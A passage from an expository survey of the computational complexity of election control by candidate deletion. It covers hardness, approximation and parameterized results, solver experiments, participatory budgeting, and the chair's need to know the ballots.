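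Yang lists the successive procedure with few voters as open, but the method for plurality solves the case where the chair wants to stop d by single deletion. If d is winning, more than half of the voters prefer d to everyone later on the agenda, and deletions cannot change this. The chair therefore needs someone who comes before d to win. For each such rival, he tries every majority of the voters and deletes all candidates after the rival whom at least one voter in that majority ranks above the rival. If this requires at most k deletions and does not remove d, the chair succeeds, because the rival or someone even earlier on the agenda wins. With m candidates and n voters, this takes about m² · n · 2ⁿ steps, the same bound as for plurality.

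## What the hardness does and does not protect against

Researchers on election control call a voting rule "resistant" to an attack if the chair's problem is NP-hard, and "vulnerable" if he can solve it in polynomial time. Plurality is resistant to a chair who deletes candidates one at a time to stop d, and Borda is vulnerable. A resistant rule does not necessarily keep an election safe, because the chair only has to solve the election in front of him, and he may be content with a few more deletions than necessary.

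### The claim of resistance

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick treated computational difficulty as evidence that a rule is hard to attack, and for two decades researchers looked for natural rules that resist as many types of control as possible. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2012) showed that fallback voting resists 20 of the 22 standard types, including every type that changes the set of candidates. Bucklin voting counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some candidate has a majority. Fallback voting does the same with ballots that rank only the candidates the voter approves, and if nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

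According to the same paper, the search for resistant rules is "essentially completed", but worst-case analysis is at best an indication of security. Even if P ≠ NP, a fast algorithm could give the correct answer for nearly all real elections.

The label also does not depend on the size of the electorate. Plurality counts as resistant, even though the fixed-parameter algorithm finds the best single deletions for a committee of five voters almost instantly.

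### Settling for more deletions than necessary

The decision problem is whether k deletions are enough. A chair who could succeed with ten deletions might not mind making twelve, so a fast algorithm that comes close to the minimum would be nearly as useful as an exact one. Bui and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have such algorithms. For example, a fast algorithm can find a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph and is at most twice the minimum size.

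An approximation algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time and finds a successful set of deletions whenever one exists. Its approximation ratio is the largest factor by which the size of that set can exceed the size of the smallest successful set. The ratio uses the number of deletions plus one, to avoid dividing by zero when the chair succeeds without deleting anyone.

Under plurality with many voters, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the problem of stopping d from winning by deleting candidates, within any ratio, unless P = NP. The proof uses the election built from Hitting Set, where the chair's problem stays NP-hard even with an unlimited number of deletions. Any approximation algorithm would have to find a successful set of deletions whenever one exists, so it would decide whether the chair can succeed.

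Finding a solution remains hard even when one is known to exist. If a polynomial-time algorithm could find a solution whenever one exists, anyone could run it on an arbitrary election, stop it after its guaranteed running time, and recount the votes after the deletions it proposes. If d lost the recount, a solution would exist; otherwise there would be none, because the algorithm would have found one.

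A chair who wants p to win can use a trivial approximation algorithm that deletes every other candidate. With m candidates, its approximation ratio is at most m. The algorithm works for every rule under which a lone candidate wins, but deleting 199 of 200 candidates would be conspicuous.

Bui and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this problem under plurality, starting from Minimum k-Union, in which one chooses exactly k of the given sets so that their union is as small as possible. Take the sets {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₄}, and k = 2. The best choice is the second and fourth sets, whose union has only two elements. The corresponding election has nine voters:

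- one voter for each set, who ranks its members first and p directly behind them
- three voters who rank five dummies first and p last
- two voters who rank p first

p needs four points to win alone, because the first dummy has three. So the chair has to get p points from two set voters by deleting all the members of their sets. Deleting x₃ and x₄ is enough. Deleting the dummies instead would take five deletions, more than deleting all the elements. In general, the smallest successful set of deletions is the same size as the smallest union.

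Under a conjecture about how hard it is to distinguish random hypergraphs from ones with an unusually dense part, no efficient algorithm for Minimum k-Union has an approximation ratio better than about m^(1/4). The same bound then holds for making p win by deleting candidates. The gap between m^(1/4) and m remains open.

Making p win is easier to approximate than stopping d, even though stopping a candidate is usually the easier task. This is because the chair can always make p win somehow but may have no way to stop d, and it is hard to find out whether one exists.

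Sorting the gains still gives the exact minimum for single deletion under Borda, and the fixed-parameter algorithm still gives it under plurality with few voters.

### Approximation with bundles and few voters

In the Set Cover elections for bundled deletion, the smallest successful plan is the same size as the smallest cover, because any plan with k deletions can be turned into a cover of at most k sets by the exchange argument. The t-Veto election needs one extra candidate at the top of its only ballot, so that someone can still beat d after the chair deletes every set candidate.

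A polynomial-time algorithm that never used more than twice the necessary deletions would thus find set covers at most twice the minimum size, which is impossible unless P = NP. Bui and colleagues list Set Cover as complete for Log-APX, the class of problems that can be approximated in polynomial time within a ratio proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Uriel Feige's 1998 paper *A threshold of ln n for approximating set cover* puts the limit at a ratio of about ln n for n elements. The logarithmic limit also applies to bundled deletion, with the same small numbers of voters for which the problem is NP-hard.

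Under plurality with a fixed number of voters, the chair can reach this limit. He guesses which candidate each voter will rank highest after the deletions, which gives at most mⁿ combinations for n voters. For each combination in which d loses, he must delete every candidate whom a voter ranks above her final favourite, without using bundles that contain d or one of the favourites. This is a Set Cover instance. The standard greedy method repeatedly picks the bundle that removes the most candidates still to be deleted, and it uses at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of bundles. With 200 candidates, that factor is about 6.3. Guessing t candidates per voter extends the method to t-Approval and t-Veto for fixed t.

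Borda does not allow even this. With two voters, it can be NP-hard to decide whether any number of bundled deletions stops d. To show this, one changes the votes so that deleting a set candidate costs p a point relative to d:

- voter 1: d, element candidates, dummies, p, set candidates
- voter 2: p, set candidates in reverse order, d, element candidates, dummies

If there are q sets and the cover may use at most h < q of them, the election has h + 1 copies of each element and q − h − 1 dummies. Each set candidate's bundle contains that candidate and all copies of the elements in the corresponding set. The bundles of the copies and dummies contain d, so the chair may not choose those bundles.

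The lead of d over p is the number of remaining copies and dummies minus the number of remaining set candidates. In the four-element example with h = 2, there are twelve copies and one dummy, and d starts nine points ahead.

| Deleted | Copies and dummies left | Set candidates left | Lead of d over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₁ and s₃ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| s₁, s₃ and s₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
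| all four | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only s₁ and s₂ put p ahead. The three sets in the fourth row also form a cover, but the third deletion takes away the point p needed. If a copy of any element remains, all h + 1 copies do, and they are enough to keep d level or ahead. No set candidate can overtake d, because the reversed order cancels out his gains from other set candidates. The chair can therefore stop d exactly when a cover of at most h sets exists, however many deletions he is allowed. So, as with single deletion under plurality, no approximation algorithm exists unless P = NP.

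### Small budgets

A chair who wants to avoid attention will delete few candidates, which raises the question of whether the problem is easy when the budget is small. Parameterized complexity places a series of classes between FPT and XP, beginning with W[1] and W[2]. A problem is W[2]-hard in the parameter k if every problem in W[2] has a reduction to it in which the new parameter is bounded by a function of the old one alone. Such a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm for k unless FPT equals W[2].

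Set Cover is W[2]-complete in the number of chosen sets, and this number becomes the chair's budget in the reduction. Stopping d by bundled deletion is therefore W[2]-hard in the number of deletions, even with at most three voters. This makes a fixed-parameter algorithm unlikely even when the parameter combines the number of deletions and the number of voters.

In *Parameterized Control Complexity in Bucklin Voting and in Fallback Voting*, Erdélyi and Fellows also proved that control by deleting individual candidates under these two systems is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of deletions, whether the chair wants to stop a candidate or make one win. The Hitting Set election for plurality gives no such result, because its deletion budget is the number of elements left out of the hitting set, so a small hitting set means a large budget.

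W[2]-hardness concerns how the running time grows, and offers little protection when k is very small. With 200 candidates, the number of ways to delete exactly k of the other 199 is:

| Deletions | Selections | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 million | about a millisecond |
| 6 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 80 seconds |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 months |

The first part of this table covers a hiring committee that can plausibly cite only three or four reasons for rejecting applicants. The committee's chair can try every combination of bundles under any of these rules.

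### Experiments with heuristics and solvers

Rothe and Schend (2012) were the first to test hard control problems experimentally, in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*. They generated 500 elections for each of 36 combinations of sizes, ranging from 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters. In one model, every ranking was equally likely. In the other, called Two Mainstreams, each voter had a one-in-three chance of following each of two main rankings, and otherwise voted differently.

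Their program searched through sets of candidates in a promising order and gave up after ten minutes. To stop a candidate by deleting others, it started with those whom the fewest voters preferred to him, since their removal would rarely move him up. The results for this type of control were:

| Rule and model | Elections in which the chair succeeded, lowest and highest share across sizes | Searches without an answer |
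|---|---|---|
| Bucklin, all rankings equally likely | 48% to 99% | 7% |
| Bucklin, Two Mainstreams | 25% to 77% | 18% |
| Fallback, all rankings equally likely | 8% to 78% | 15% |
| Fallback, Two Mainstreams | 12% to 63% | 22% |

The figures for plurality are identical to those for fallback voting in every column, which suggests a copying error, so they are poor evidence about plurality. For Bucklin voting, the program failed to reach an answer more often when the chair wanted to make a candidate win than when the chair wanted to prevent a win. It failed about twice as often in the Two Mainstreams model and almost five times as often in the other model.

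The success rates are lower bounds, since some of the unfinished searches may have had a solution. Rothe and Schend suggest that the elections in hardness proofs have a complicated structure that random votes seldom produce. Real votes are not random, so the experiments are better evidence about typical difficulty under these two models than about any particular committee. *Control complexity in Bucklin and fallback voting* (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2015) continued the experimental work on those two rules.

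General-purpose solvers did better on real data. In *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018) expressed the problem of making a candidate win as an integer program. For plurality, the program has a yes-or-no variable for each candidate, showing whether the candidate stays, and one for each pair of voter and candidate, showing whether the candidate is the voter's first choice among those who stay. They ran the solver CPLEX on a desktop computer, using 627 elections from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data that includes political elections, sports results and web searches.

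For plurality, the solver found the smallest set of deletions in all 627 elections. It took less than a second in 613 of them and about 324 seconds in the slowest. Of the 627 elections, 523 had fewer than ten candidates. Another 27 had at least 100 candidates, typically with four or five voters, and the solver took at most 2.2 seconds on each of these.

Bucklin voting was harder for the solver, which again found every optimum but took about eight and a half hours on the slowest election. NP-hardness does not predict this difference, because control by deleting candidates is NP-hard under both rules.

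Polyakovskiy and colleagues describe how to adapt their programs to stopping a candidate but did not test this version. The adapted program requires that at least one rival match d, instead of requiring that p beat everyone, and it adds a yes-or-no variable for each rival. To handle bundles, it would need only constraints that remove a candidate exactly when the chair chooses a bundle containing him. No published experiment appears to cover bundled deletion with few voters, so its difficulty in practice is an open question. The results for plurality give some reason to expect that a solver would handle elections the size of a hiring committee's.

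### Participatory budgeting

More recent work studies the same kind of control in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a city should fund with part of its money. Under the common rule GreedyAV, each voter approves any number of projects. The city then goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that still fits the budget. GreedyCost instead orders the projects by approvals per unit of cost.

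Under these rules, deleting a project can make a winning project lose because it frees money, whereas in approval voting with one winner, deleting other candidates can never make the winner lose. Suppose the budget is 10, and projects a, b and d, in decreasing order of approval, cost 6, 7 and 4. The city funds a, cannot afford b, and spends the remaining 4 on d. If the organizer deletes a, the city funds b, and the remaining 3 is too little for d.

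Schierreich and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Sequential Participatory Budgeting Rules*, study control when the candidates are projects with costs. The problem is NP-complete even for a constant number of voters, although each deletion removes only one project. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters combined with the number of different costs, provided that the rule breaks ties in a suitable way. It is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of different costs combined with the number of projects the organizer may add or delete.

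Approximation helps little. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of m^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, where m is the number of projects. A simple algorithm achieves a ratio of m/c for any constant c, which is close to this limit.

In participatory budgeting, the hardness is mainly an obstacle to a useful calculation. The smallest number of projects whose removal would get a losing project funded measures how close that project came to winning, and an organizer can use it to explain the result to the project's supporters. In 2025, Piotr Faliszewski and others computed such measures on real budgeting data and found that the number of projects to remove tends to be small. Schierreich and Sornat therefore recommend parameterized algorithms over approximation for computing it.

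### What the chair has to know

All these results assume that the chair knows every ballot. In a small group, where single deletion is computationally easy, not knowing the votes may be the chair's main obstacle.

He often needs much less than the full rankings. In the earlier three-voter plurality election, the ballots were:

- voter 1: d, a, b, c, e
- voter 2: a, c, e, d, b
- voter 3: b, c, e, d, a

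Deleting a and b gives c two of the three points. To be sure of this, the chair only has to know that voter 2 prefers only a to c and that voter 3 prefers only b to c. He can be wrong about the rest of their rankings and about everything on voter 1's ballot. To put p ahead of d under Borda, he only needs to know which of the two each voter prefers and which candidates she ranks between them.

A mistake about the relevant part of a ballot can ruin the chair's plan. If voter 3 actually prefers e to c, then after the deletions d, c and e have one point each, and d still shares first place. Suppose the chair judges the relevant part of each ballot correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. His chance of being right about every voter is 81 per cent with two voters but only 1.5 per cent with 40. With many voters he can tolerate some errors if the margin is wide, and he may be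 able to learn the totals from polls. In the 43-voter election built from Hitting Set, however, p beats d by a single point, so misjudging one supporter of p is enough to make the plan fail.

Chen and colleagues expect that members of a small group can predict one another's votes. Whether they can depends partly on when the chair deletes candidates. If a committee discusses all the applicants at length before the chair draws up the shortlist, he may know enough to predict the votes. If he draws it up before anyone has stated a preference, he has to guess, and a fast algorithm is of little use to him.
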